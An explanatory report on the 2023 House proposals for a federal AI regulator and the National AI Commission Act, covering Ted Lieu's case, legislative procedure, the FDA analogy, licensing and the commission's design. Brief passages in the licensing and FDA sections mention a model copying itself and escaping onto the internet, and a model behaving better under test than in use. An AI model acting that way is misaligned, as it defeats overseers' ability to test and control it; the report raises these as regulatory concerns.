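# The 2023 House proposals for a federal AI agency and a National AI Commission

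## What was proposed in 2023, and how does a House bill live or die?

The *National AI Commission Act* (2023), or H.R. 4223, was a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives to create a temporary panel of experts that would advise Congress and the president on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 20 June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat. On 23 January, Lieu had published a New York Times opinion piece, *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023), calling for a federal agency to regulate AI. He doubted that Congress would create one outright, so he wanted a commission to first recommend how to build it. Lieu's proposal for an agency never became a bill, and the commission bill stayed in a House committee until it expired on 3 January 2025.

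### Federal AI policy in January 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months before Lieu's article appeared, and Lieu used it to write his opening paragraph. The United States had no general law on AI at the time. It still had none in June 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Congress had passed narrower provisions, but none gave any official broad authority over how companies develop or use AI.

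Existing regulators oversaw AI in their own fields instead, which policy writers call the sectoral approach. The Food and Drug Administration dealt with AI in medical devices, the highway safety regulator with automated driving, and bank supervisors with lending models, each under laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. Lieu described the overall position as "virtually zero regulation."

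The closest thing to a general federal policy on AI was a guidance document. Congress had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that develops technical standards, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. A second draft was out when Lieu wrote his article. He praised the work but complained that its suggestions were not binding and that it had no way to enforce them. NIST released the final version, the AI Risk Management Framework, on 26 January 2023, three days after his article and after 18 months of work with companies and public bodies. It was for "voluntary use" by organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, took part in the launch. Their committee received Lieu's bill five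 months later.

### The three sponsors

Lieu was one of very few members of Congress with any training in computing. According to *Congressman Ted Lieu*, a profile in a UCLA magazine (Selvin, 2023), he studied computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown, served on active duty as an Air Force lawyer, and spent nine years in the California legislature before joining the House in 2015. In his article, Lieu counted three members with a computer science degree, including himself, and TIME gave the same figure, out of 535. Selvin wrote of four with a computer science "background", which may be a looser test. By 2023 Lieu was also vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, a senior position in the minority party.

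On the day NIST released its framework, Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written from a two-sentence prompt. The resolution supported congressional attention to AI. A release from his office, *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presented it as a first in the history of Congress. A resolution of this sort expresses an opinion and cannot become law.

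Buck was a less obvious partner. He was a former prosecutor in his fifth term. In Colorado Politics' *‘Crushed’: Ken Buck amps up battle against big tech in new book* (2023), he says he was a staunch free-market conservative until he heard testimony at a 2020 antitrust hearing in Boulder. He was the only Republican who attended, and he had expected to waste his time. His book attacking the large technology companies came out six days before Lieu's article. Axios' *Ken Buck's post-Congress tech reflections* (2024) recounts that Buck had also worked with David Cicilline, a Democrat, on an antitrust investigation that led to a package of bills, which stalled in the Senate.

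Lieu and Buck backed the commission for somewhat different reasons. Lieu had presented it as the way to get to an agency. In the sponsors' joint announcement, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Ted Lieu's office, 2023), Buck said that AI might pose a great risk to national security and that he wanted Congress to hear from experts "before the government takes action". A member wary of hasty government action could support the same bill as a way to slow it down.

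Eshoo was a senior member of the House. Silicon Valley voters first elected her in 1992, and she became known for her work on data privacy and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, according to Nextgov's *Longtime Silicon Valley representative announces retirement* (2023). She was a close ally of former Speaker Nancy Pelosi and co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, an informal bipartisan group.

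Both of Lieu's partners left the House. Eshoo announced on 21 November 2023 that she would not run again (Roll Call, *Eshoo, longtime Silicon Valley lawmaker, announces plans to retire*, 2023). Buck resigned mid-term, effective 22 March 2024, and his letter is in the Congressional Record (2024), the official account of proceedings. He called Congress "dysfunctional" and told Axios after he left that legislation on AI was "very important".

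### Agency, commission, task force

A federal agency is a permanent body in the executive branch that can write and enforce rules under powers given by Congress. Its rules bind people and courts as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days, and may change the proposal in response. It then publishes the final rule with its reasons, and the rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. White House officials review significant rules before publication. Afterwards, a court can strike a rule down, for instance if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers, and Congress can repeal it. An AI agency could therefore have imposed binding requirements on companies,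 within limits that Congress set and could change.

A study commission has no such power. It is a temporary body of appointed experts that investigates a question and makes recommendations. Congress has set up more than 170 of them since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). The label causes confusion because some permanent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, are also called commissions. So the Research Service counts a body as a congressional commission only if Congress establishes it for a limited time to advise or to commemorate something, legislators choose at least some of its members, and it must report to Congress.

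Lieu's commission would have met that definition. Its final report was to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" for AI, but the report itself would not have been binding. No company would have faced a new obligation until Congress passed a second law or an existing agency acted under powers it already held.

House party leaders can form a task force of sitting members on their own authority, without a law and therefore without a Senate vote or presidential signature. They formed one on AI on 20 February 2024, when efforts to pass AI legislation had stalled, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced that Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had each chosen twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair and Lieu was co-chair. The members included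 Eshoo but not Buck.

The leaders asked the task force for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted that the task force would not write legislation. Formally, it could do no more than a study commission. But unlike outside experts on a commission, the legislators who signed its report could introduce a bill based on it, argue for that bill in their own committees and vote on it.

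### The path of a House bill

Congress had to pass a law to create either an agency with new powers or a commission of the kind Lieu wanted. Any member of the House can introduce a bill by dropping it in the "hopper", a wooden box on the House floor, or by filing it electronically. Most bills go no further than the next step. Between 1973 and 2018, the House passed an average of 13.8 percent of the measures that its members introduced in each two-year Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*. That figure includes resolutions on the House's own affairs, and a bill that passes the House must still go to the Senate and the president.

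Once a bill has a number, the Speaker refers it to the committee that covers its subject. In choosing the committee, the Speaker follows the advice of the parliamentarian, the House's nonpartisan expert on procedure, in virtually every case. H.R. 4223 went to the Science Committee on the day Lieu introduced it. From then on it belonged to the House, so Lieu could not revise it or take it back. The House could have passed it even if he had left Congress, and Buck's resignation likewise had no effect on its formal standing.

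The committee's chair has the most power over what happens next. A committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and the chair decides which ones get a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend a bill and decide by majority vote whether to report it to the full House. A bill can skip the hearing, and some bills reach the floor without a markup. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that chairs seldom schedule a markup unless they expect to win the vote to report the bill. If the chair doesn't act on a bill, whether out of dislike or because other bills take priority, it usually goes no further.

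A bill reported by committee still needs time on the House floor, and majority-party leaders control the schedule. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. This suits bills with support in both parties. For most others, the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, proposes terms of debate, and a simple majority can then pass the bill. Republicans held the House in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), so a Democratic sponsor such as Lieu depended on a Republican chair for a markup and on Republican leaders for a vote.

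In the Senate, which Democrats controlled in those years, the majority leader normally proposes what to take up, but any senator can object, and ending debate over opposition usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text, so House sponsors often look for a senator to introduce a companion bill, a matching measure that lets the two chambers work in parallel. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had promised one for the AI commission. Once both chambers pass a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does.

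All of this has to happen within a single Congress, which lasts two years. Bills that have not become law by the end of it die. A sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, which gets a new number and a new committee referral.

H.R. 4223 died when the 118th Congress adjourned for good on 3 January 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists two entries in the bill's history, its introduction and its referral, both on 20 June 2023. Eight more members, four from each party, cosponsored the bill, but the committee took no recorded action. Nextgov's *Here are the tech bills the 118th Congress passed* (2025) reported that many of that Congress's other proposals on AI and the government's use of it also failed to become law.

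### Timeline

- 23 January 2023: Lieu calls in the New York Times for a federal agency to regulate AI, with a commission to design it.
- 26 January 2023: NIST releases its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Lieu introduces the resolution that ChatGPT wrote.
- 20 June 2023: Lieu, Buck and Eshoo introduce the National AI Commission Act, and the Speaker refers it to the Science Committee.
- 21 November 2023: Eshoo announces that she will retire at the end of her term.
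- 20 February 2024: Johnson and Jeffries announce the House task force on AI, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair.
- 22 March 2024: Buck's resignation takes effect.
- 17 December 2024: The task force delivers its report, which Lieu describes as "only the first step" in Hakeem Jeffries's office's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).
- 3 January 2025: The 118th Congress ends, and H.R. 4223 dies with it.

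## Why did Ted Lieu call for an AI agency, and how strong was his case?

Ted Lieu argued that AI had too many uses for Congress to write a law for each, so it should hand the job to an agency of specialists who could make rules faster and fix their own mistakes. Few people in the 2023 debate wanted Congress to write the detailed rules itself. The disagreement was over whether a new agency was needed, given that the regulators of cars, medicines and aircraft already had specialists and legal powers.

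### The article and the resolution

Lieu opened his article with a paragraph about autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased AI systems making decisions about people's lives, and hackers launching devastating cyberattacks. Then he revealed that ChatGPT had written it in a few seconds. He had asked the program for "an attention grabbing first paragraph" of an opinion piece about why the government should regulate AI, and he was surprised by how well the result matched his own views.

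Lieu wrote that he was "enthralled" by AI but "freaked out" by AI that nobody checks or regulates. The headline left out that qualification. He praised systems that catch credit card fraud, forecast the weather and detect diseases early, and he didn't ask anyone to stop building them.

Lieu described some harms as merely disruptive. Teachers and newspaper editors might struggle to tell whether a person or a program had written a text, and fake videos could look real. He warned that other harms could be deadly, and cited a Tesla that had stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel the previous Thanksgiving, apparently while using the company's "full self-driving" feature. Nine people were hurt in the pile-up, though Lieu acknowledged that investigators had not fully established the cause. He also wrote that social media algorithms had helped radicalize foreign terrorists and white supremacists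 at home, but gave no example.

Lieu gave the most detail on facial recognition. The systems that police use are less accurate for people with darker skin, so officers may misidentify innocent people. A Los Angeles soccer club also used the technology for its team and staff, and the owner of Madison Square Garden had used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing the company. He warned that without regulation, governments and companies could know exactly where people are and what they are doing.

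The weapons and cyberattacks from ChatGPT's paragraph do not come up again. The harms that Lieu chose himself were closer to the everyday business of regulators: road safety, discrimination, privacy. (He talked much more about catastrophe later in the year.)

Lieu's main evidence against leaving AI regulation to Congress was his own bill on police use of facial recognition, introduced in 2022. He and his staff had worked on it with privacy and technology experts for more than two years, and he expected to need more time to build the support to pass it. Because the bill covered only one use of AI, he concluded that passing a separate law for every use would be "virtually impossible".

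The missing votes are better evidence for an agency than the two years of drafting. An agency writing the same rule would have to consult many of the same people, but with rulemaking powers it wouldn't need a new majority in both chambers each time someone found a new use for AI. Lieu made this point more bluntly in September at an online panel held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the event transcript, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he said that Congress lacked the "bandwidth" to regulate AI application by application and that members were busy trying to keep the government from shutting down.

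Lieu wanted the agency to regulate only some uses of AI. He wrote that a self-driving car that can exceed 100 miles per hour needed regulation, but that the AI in a smart toaster probably did not. He left it to the proposed commission to work out which uses to regulate and what standards should apply.

Ted Lieu's office also published the prompt behind the House resolution that ChatGPT wrote for him that week. It began "You are Congressman Ted Lieu" and asked for a comprehensive resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". ChatGPT wrote four introductory clauses on AI's potential to raise productivity and improve health care, its rapid progress, and Congress's duty to keep it safe and spread its benefits widely. In the operative clause, the House "supports Congress focusing on AI" for those purposes. The resolution mentions no agency, rule or specific harm. In Spectrum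 News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), Lieu said he wanted to encourage Congress to better understand what AI is and how people can use it, for good and for bad.

The resolution was a stunt that added nothing to the policy argument, but it showed a difficulty that Lieu had not addressed in his article. The same program had written a newspaper paragraph and a piece of legislation in one week. No single regulator's field covers a product like that, and this became one of the better arguments for a new agency.

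### Speed, expertise and correcting mistakes

Lieu preferred an agency to Congress because it would be "nimbler", experts would staff it, and it could reverse a decision that turned out to be wrong. Legal scholars had been making similar arguments for almost a decade, although he cited none of them, and they had quite different agencies in mind.

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small body of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, legislators and courts. He called it "deeply inadvisable" to create a full enforcement agency so early. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. The incentive to seek certification would come from lawsuits. Someone injured by a certified system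 would have to prove negligence, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable without proof of fault, and the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, went furthest. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), he called for an agency that could keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe and effective.

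Even Scherer had doubts about how quickly regulators could act. He warned that by the time a federal rule has been through White House review and public comment, the product may already have hurt people or become obsolete. Calo pointed to agencies that had got stuck. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequencies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission seemed no closer to a solution on high-speed trading than it had been just after the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost a significant part of its value within minutes. Agencies can also move too quickly. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved robotic surgery too fast by treating it as a version of existing keyhole surgery.

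Lieu only needed an agency to be faster than Congress, though, and Congress is slow. Scherer pointed out that agencies can also act without a formal rule, by publishing standards and safety information that shape what an industry does without approving or banning anything. But the agency would be faster only once it was running, and Congress would first have to pass a law to create it, which Lieu himself called "a difficult and huge undertaking".

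Expertise is a stronger reason, and Calo's paper illustrates it well. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars were accelerating on their own, Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The highway safety regulator didn't have the expertise to tell software problems from hardware problems, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep turning to NASA whenever a car malfunctioned. But the episode can also be read as a success for the existing system, since the regulator found the expertise it needed elsewhere in government.

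A new agency might have trouble hiring. Scherer argued that when a technology is young, the few people who understand it can earn far more in the private sector, so they stay out of government when it needs them most. AI research had also changed direction repeatedly over six decades, so experts on one generation of systems might misjudge the next. Tutt argued that one central agency could attract better people than fifty states or ten separate agencies competing for them. Calo hoped that a decent salary and the glamour of robotics would help. Neither had much evidence that these attractions would be enough.

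Calo's account of Nevada supports Lieu's point about correcting mistakes. In 2011 the state passed the first law on driverless cars and defined them as any vehicle in which AI takes the place of a human operator. Commentators pointed out that this covered cars already on sale, because crash-avoidance systems also briefly take over from the driver. The legislature had to repeal the definition and pass another. An agency could have amended its own rule without a vote of the legislature, though it would still have had to go through notice and comment.

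An agency cannot correct its own founding law. Congress usually sets the leadership structure and rulemaking procedures when it creates an agency, and Scherer thought that much of the flexibility disappears at that point. This is a serious problem for a technology whose risks people do not yet understand.

An agency may also be unwilling to correct itself because of regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, and Neil Chilson made this their main argument against an AI agency in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an FDA for Algorithms* (June 2023). They argued that the risk is highest for a regulator devoted to one industry, because neither it nor the established companies want new developments to disrupt them. The leading AI companies would help write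 the first rules and would gain from rules that raised their rivals' costs.

Tutt gave conflicting replies to this objection. He quoted the argument that two agencies are harder to capture than one, which is a reason to have an AI agency alongside the existing regulators. But he also wanted the AI agency to have the final say over algorithmic safety in every kind of product, which would concentrate power again. He accepted that risk because he thought the likelier alternative was "incoherence and inaction". Scherer argued more simply that money buys influence in legislatures, agencies and courts alike. That seems roughly right, so the risk of capture is a reason to design an agency carefully but a poor reason to prefer Congress.

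Congress could also have avoided the choice by passing a general liability law and leaving the details to the courts. Scherer took this option seriously, since his own plan depends on lawsuits, but he did not think courts could manage alone. Courts act only after someone has been hurt, and they look at the accident before them rather than a technology's overall record. Lawyers also pick cases for the likely payout. No lawyer would bring a case for someone an AI system had helped overall, even if it had helped far more people than it had harmed.

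### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Lieu used the FDA to answer the worry that AI is too poorly understood to regulate. He wrote that the ways molecules affect millions of different people are also complicated and poorly understood, yet Congress created an agency to regulate drugs. This is a fair reply. Accepting it doesn't require regulating AI the way the FDA regulates medicines, and Lieu's article did not propose that companies get approval before releasing a product.

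Other people did propose it. Tutt made the most thorough case, which was largely historical. The 1906 law behind the FDA set basic rules on purity and labeling. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year Congress passed a law that let the FDA review drugs before they went on sale. Testing remained loose until thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. The FDA had delayed approving it in the United States for a year because the manufacturer's claims did not match the results of animal trials. Congress then tightened the rules on clinical trials.

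Tutt concluded that the country should create an AI regulator before a disaster forces it to. The history shows that Congress tends to wait for a disaster, but it doesn't show whether AI will cause a similar one. On that question, Tutt relied on the similarity between drugs and algorithms, which can both fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The history also slightly weakens Lieu's third reason, because the FDA could not close the gaps in its own powers and Congress had to do it in 1938 and 1962.

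The most careful test of the analogy, Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), came after Lieu's article and started from how drug approval works. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy people for basic toxicity, then on patients to see whether it is safe and effective. The FDA observes the trials, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency has reviewed the results and approved it. Required testing and the veto together make the system powerful. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would, and they have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because their future profits depend on the next approval.

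All of this depends on conditions that drugs mostly meet. The product is a particular molecule, which the regulator can identify. The regulator knows many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and has established ways to measure them. Trials are hard to hide, and so is the sale of an unapproved drug, because insurers, doctors and hospitals keep some watch over what patients take.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, fits these conditions badly. Other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new software after its release, and each change may alter the risks, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. Some possible harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compared this with the tests that regulators ran on banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in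 house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. And while a failed drug is usually harmless if it is never sold, someone can steal or copy an unreleased AI model, in which case an approval decision just before release comes too late.

Tutt partly answered this by proposing to approve an algorithm for a particular use. His example was a cruise-control system that an agency might approve only for highways. To get approval, the developer of a self-driving system might have to show that it was as safe per mile as a typical car driven in 2012. Approval by use works well for the fast car in Lieu's article, but much less well for ChatGPT, which people use for thousands of purposes. Lieu distinguished the toaster from the car by what the AI was for, and a general-purpose model doesn't fall clearly on either side.

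Carpenter and Ezell did not call approval impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators may notice it even if the developer doesn't disclose it. High costs may also keep the number of developers small enough for an agency to watch, and testing methods may improve. The FDA doesn't live up to the ideal either. Five years after it approved the new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct follow-up studies.

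The weaknesses of the analogy are therefore a strong argument against copying drug approval for general-purpose models, at least with the tests available when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. They give much less reason to oppose an agency altogether, since it could set standards, require disclosure or investigate accidents without approving anything in advance.

### A new agency or the existing ones?

Jay Obernolte, who later chaired the House task force, posed the choice as one between a new agency and the sectoral approach. Lieu's article was weakest on this choice. It cited speed, expertise and the power to correct errors as an agency's advantages over Congress, but existing agencies have those advantages too. Lieu's argument therefore supports delegating the work, but not creating a new agency to do it.

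Thierer pressed this point at the Brookings panel. He said the federal government had 434 agencies and 2.2 million employees, and it was odd to suppose that none of them was interested in AI. He pointed to the regulators of medical devices and driverless cars, and to the Federal Trade Commission, which had warned that it would pursue companies that lied about what their AI could do. He admitted that he wasn't usually "an apologist for the administrative state", but said Congress should use the powers that agencies already had before adding new ones.

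Lieu's examples support both sides of the debate over a new agency. The highway safety regulator already had jurisdiction over the Tesla, and it can order a recall. Police use of facial recognition is harder to assign to an existing regulator, because the agencies that regulate products don't supervise local police forces.

In their Federalist Society essay, Thierer and Chilson also questioned what a new agency would be expert in. The usual reason for creating one is to gather specialized knowledge in one place. They accepted that AI systems share a core of technical knowledge, and that bringing those skills together might have some benefit. But they argued that deciding whether a particular use is acceptable also takes knowledge of fields such as transportation or policing, which dozens of agencies already had. An agency with authority over every use of AI would, in their view, regulate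 the whole economy and become "a shadow legislator", replacing Congress instead of helping it.

Tutt had argued the opposite, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two regulators could then hold it to different standards without learning from each other's mistakes. He also borrowed an argument that the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had made for a single regulator of consumer credit. They wrote that bank supervisors had the authority to protect borrowers but that their main mission was to protect the banks' profitability, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated to protect borrowers but lacked the authority. Tutt expected safety agencies to behave like the bank supervisors, each with power over a small part of AI and little interest in using it. By 2023, Thierer's examples made that lack of interest harder to assume, although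 a warning from the Federal Trade Commission is weaker evidence of interest than a penalty.

I think these arguments are surprisingly compatible. If all fields need the same technical knowledge but different judgments about acceptable use, the natural arrangement is a central technical staff that helps the existing regulators and leaves the decisions to them.

That is close to what Calo had proposed in 2014, and it avoids most of Thierer and Chilson's objections because an adviser makes no rules that companies could turn to their advantage. Calo conceded that existing bodies such as NIST could fill the role in theory. He preferred a new body because an office with a narrow job, such as setting standards, would be an awkward fit as an adviser to everyone. He also wanted the beginnings of an agency in place in case robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting.

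Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist on the Brookings panel, agreed with Thierer that the government should use the laws and agencies it already had. But she said no regulator had built rules for AI systems that act on their own in markets and politics. She also doubted that the existing tools could keep up with the technology's complexity and speed.

### Licenses and a register of models

The best-known call for an agency in 2023 came from the industry. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do about AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The AI Now Institute's *Why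 an Independent Agency and Why the FDA?* gives his fuller answer, which also called for safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and for independent experts to audit the results. The law firm Pillsbury counted three Democrats, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and one Republican, Lindsey Graham, among the senators who supported an agency at the hearing.

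Lieu would have regulated AI according to its use, whereas Altman would have regulated it according to its capability. A capability threshold can be applied to a general-purpose model, which has no single use to test, and it exempts simple AI such as the software in a toaster.

Licensing only the largest models would also leave out smaller ones that are good enough for many purposes. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compared AI licenses with broadcast licenses, which work because the airwaves are scarce. AI models are not scarce, and anyone can download smaller ones. How much this matters depends on what the smaller models can do. If only the largest are dangerous, a threshold that exempts the rest works as intended.

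Thierer and Chilson were suspicious of how warmly the senators had received a company asking for regulation. A license that OpenAI could afford might keep out a smaller competitor or an open-source project. The AI Now Institute, which is much more critical of technology companies, saw value in making companies vet their systems before release, but it also warned that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from the enforcement powers agencies already had. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, added that people disagreed about which harms regulation should address, and that lawyers sometimes proposed rules that might be technically impossible.

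Anton Korinek, the economist who moderated the Brookings panel, had been arguing for an AI agency for more than two years. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, he said, so AI systems become more powerful as they become more intelligent, which makes both deliberate misuse and accidents more dangerous. The government knew very little about what the leading companies were building, beyond what they had agreed to share voluntarily. Korinek acknowledged that regulation could protect established companies from competition and weaken the United States against other countries. Because his argument is about the most advanced systems, it offers little support for an agency that also covers hiring software and facial recognition.

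Hadfield proposed a smaller first step, developed with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers of the largest models would have to register them with a national agency, and nobody could legally sell or use an unregistered one. Developers would have to disclose each model's size and training data, what they knew about its abilities, and which tests they had run. She compared this to registering a corporation, which must give the state an address and the names of responsible people before it can do business. The register would be a "seed crystal" for a full agency. Licenses, standards and enforcement could follow once officials knew enough to design them. In the meantime, the government could refuse or withdraw a registration, for example if a developer supplied a forbidden customer.

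Lieu was open to a register but wasn't sure how much it would reveal. He said very few companies could build such models, since ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 expensive chips, so the government basically knew who they were. Hadfield answered that the government could know the companies' names without knowing what they had built. Developers had disclosed such details about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but not about the largest models since. University researchers also could not reproduce or test the new models in their own laboratories, which she thought was a first in the history of technology. Her argument seems stronger, because almost everything on her list of disclosures concerned the models themselves.

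Thierer's broadest objection was that no American rule could reach foreign developers. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon 180B, an open model more than twice the size of Meta's largest, and China had 227 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that the count probably reflected machines with ordinary processors. American companies dominated the specialized chips that AI depends on, so the United States had more influence than Thierer suggested. Hendrycks also argued that voluntary promises might not be enough. Developers might all prefer to be more careful, but any company that slows down alone falls behind the others, and only a common rule lets them slow down together.

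Thierer objected less to registration than to the rest. He was "all right with certain types" of it and expected the debate to end up somewhere around transparency, provided the rules protected trade secrets and security. Hadfield did not want to start with licenses. They still disagreed about urgency. Thierer thought that people had studied AI more thoroughly before it spread than any earlier technology, and that society could muddle through as problems appeared. Hadfield thought that the government was losing track of the technology while it waited.

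A register needs an office to run it, but that office could be part of an existing department. By the time of the panel, Lieu was "agnostic" about whether the powers should go to one new agency or to several existing ones, and he wanted the commission to advise Congress on the choice.

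## What would the National AI Commission have been, and what could it do?

H.R. 4223 would have created a National AI Commission of twenty members, ten chosen by each party, with a little over two years to recommend how the United States should regulate AI. The only version of the bill is the one the U.S. House of Representatives published in June 2023, because the Science Committee never amended it. Apart from the title, it consists of one long section creating the commission and a short statement that Congress could still pass AI laws while the commission worked. The statement made no legal difference, since a commission cannot stop Congress from legislating, but it addressed the likely objection that Congress would use the study as an excuse to wait.

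### Twenty members, ten for each party

The bill placed the commission in the legislative branch, as an independent body. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022), a Congressional Research Service guide by Jacob Straus, explains why a bill might specify the branch. A commission's branch can be unclear when the president appoints some members and congressional leaders appoint others, and a commission with mostly presidential appointees may count as part of the executive branch for some purposes. Congressional leaders would have appointed twelve of this commission's twenty members, which was consistent with its placement in the legislative branch.

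Five people would have made the appointments. The president would have named eight members, and the most senior Democrat and Republican in each chamber would have named three apiece. But the president had a free choice of only four. For the other four, the opposing party's leaders in the House and the Senate would each have submitted five names, and the president would have picked two from each list. The count comes out even under a president of either party:

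| Who chooses | Democratic president | Republican president |
|---|---|---|
| President, free choice | 4 Democratic seats | 4 Republican seats |
| President, from the opposing leaders' lists | 4 Republican seats | 4 Democratic seats |
| Democratic leaders in the House and Senate | 6 Democratic seats | 6 Democratic seats |
| Republican leaders in the House and Senate | 6 Republican seats | 6 Republican seats |
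| Total | 10 to 10 | 10 to 10 |

A change of control in the House or Senate would not have altered these numbers, because the bill identified the leaders by party and not as Speaker or majority leader. Most commissions divide appointments between majority and minority leaders, according to Straus, and only a few have had an exactly even split. A 2008 law on wartime contracting, for instance, gave two appointments each to the president, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader, and one to each minority leader. With a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, each party got four members. If one party had held the presidency and both chambers, it would have had six of the eight.

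The even split applied to who chose the members, so a Republican leader could have appointed an engineer with no party affiliation. The president would also have had some influence over the other party's choices, because each list had five names and he could have passed over the critics he liked least.

Every member needed a "demonstrated background" in at least one of four fields: computing or the technical side of AI; civil society, which could include ethicists, civil liberties lawyers and artists; business and labor; and government, including national security. No field could supply a majority of members, which limited each to ten.

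Ten people from industry and ten from government would have satisfied this rule, so the commission could have had no computer scientists and nobody from civil society. It is also unclear how to count someone with several backgrounds, such as a programmer who had worked for a company and then for the Pentagon. The limit applied to the commission as a whole, but five people would have made the appointments separately, and none of them was responsible for making sure the full membership met it. The bill did not exclude serving members of Congress or executives of AI companies.

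Lieu said the breadth was deliberate. He and Buck discussed the bill at Georgetown's law school two days after introducing it. *The National AI Commission Act*, an analysis by the law firm Mintz, reports that Lieu wanted the president and the leaders to have wide discretion to find the right balance, and that he acknowledged this involved "a level of trust". Other laws have relied less on trust. The law that created a commission on long-term care, for example, listed nine interests that its members had to represent, from family caregivers to state insurance departments. Straus points out, however, that very precise requirements can rule out people who would have been useful.

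The twenty members would have elected two co-chairs from among themselves, one Democratic appointee and one Republican appointee. Under the bill's text, all members would have voted on both, so neither party's appointees would have had the exclusive right to choose their own co-chair.

### Four duties

The bill began with the commission's general aim, which was to ensure that "through regulation" the United States reduced the harms of AI, protected its lead in innovation, and took a leading role in setting long-term guardrails to keep AI in line with "values shared by all Americans". The bill did not rank these goals, explain what to do when they conflicted, or define AI. Lieu told the Georgetown audience that if Congress tried to regulate AI right away, "I'm not sure we could even define it", so defining AI was presumably the commission's job too.

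The second duty was to review what each government agency already did to oversee AI, whether it had the capacity to do it, and whether the agencies' approaches fitted together. The debate over a new agency had lacked this evidence. Adam Thierer had listed agencies with relevant powers, and Gillian Hadfield had doubted that their tools were good enough, but neither had an account of what each agency could do.

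The commission would then have had to recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed" to oversee AI. The wording allowed for a new agency, a coordinating office, or no new body. Lieu and Buck said at Georgetown that they had left this open on purpose. Under the same clause, the commission would also have considered whether an oversight structure for powerful general-purpose systems was feasible, wording that partly reflected worry about catastrophe.

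Finally, the commission was to develop a binding, risk-based approach to AI applications, building on earlier federal work and on practice abroad. Lieu gave the NIST framework, which he called "pretty good", as an example of earlier work. The commission might recommend making parts of the framework mandatory instead of starting again.

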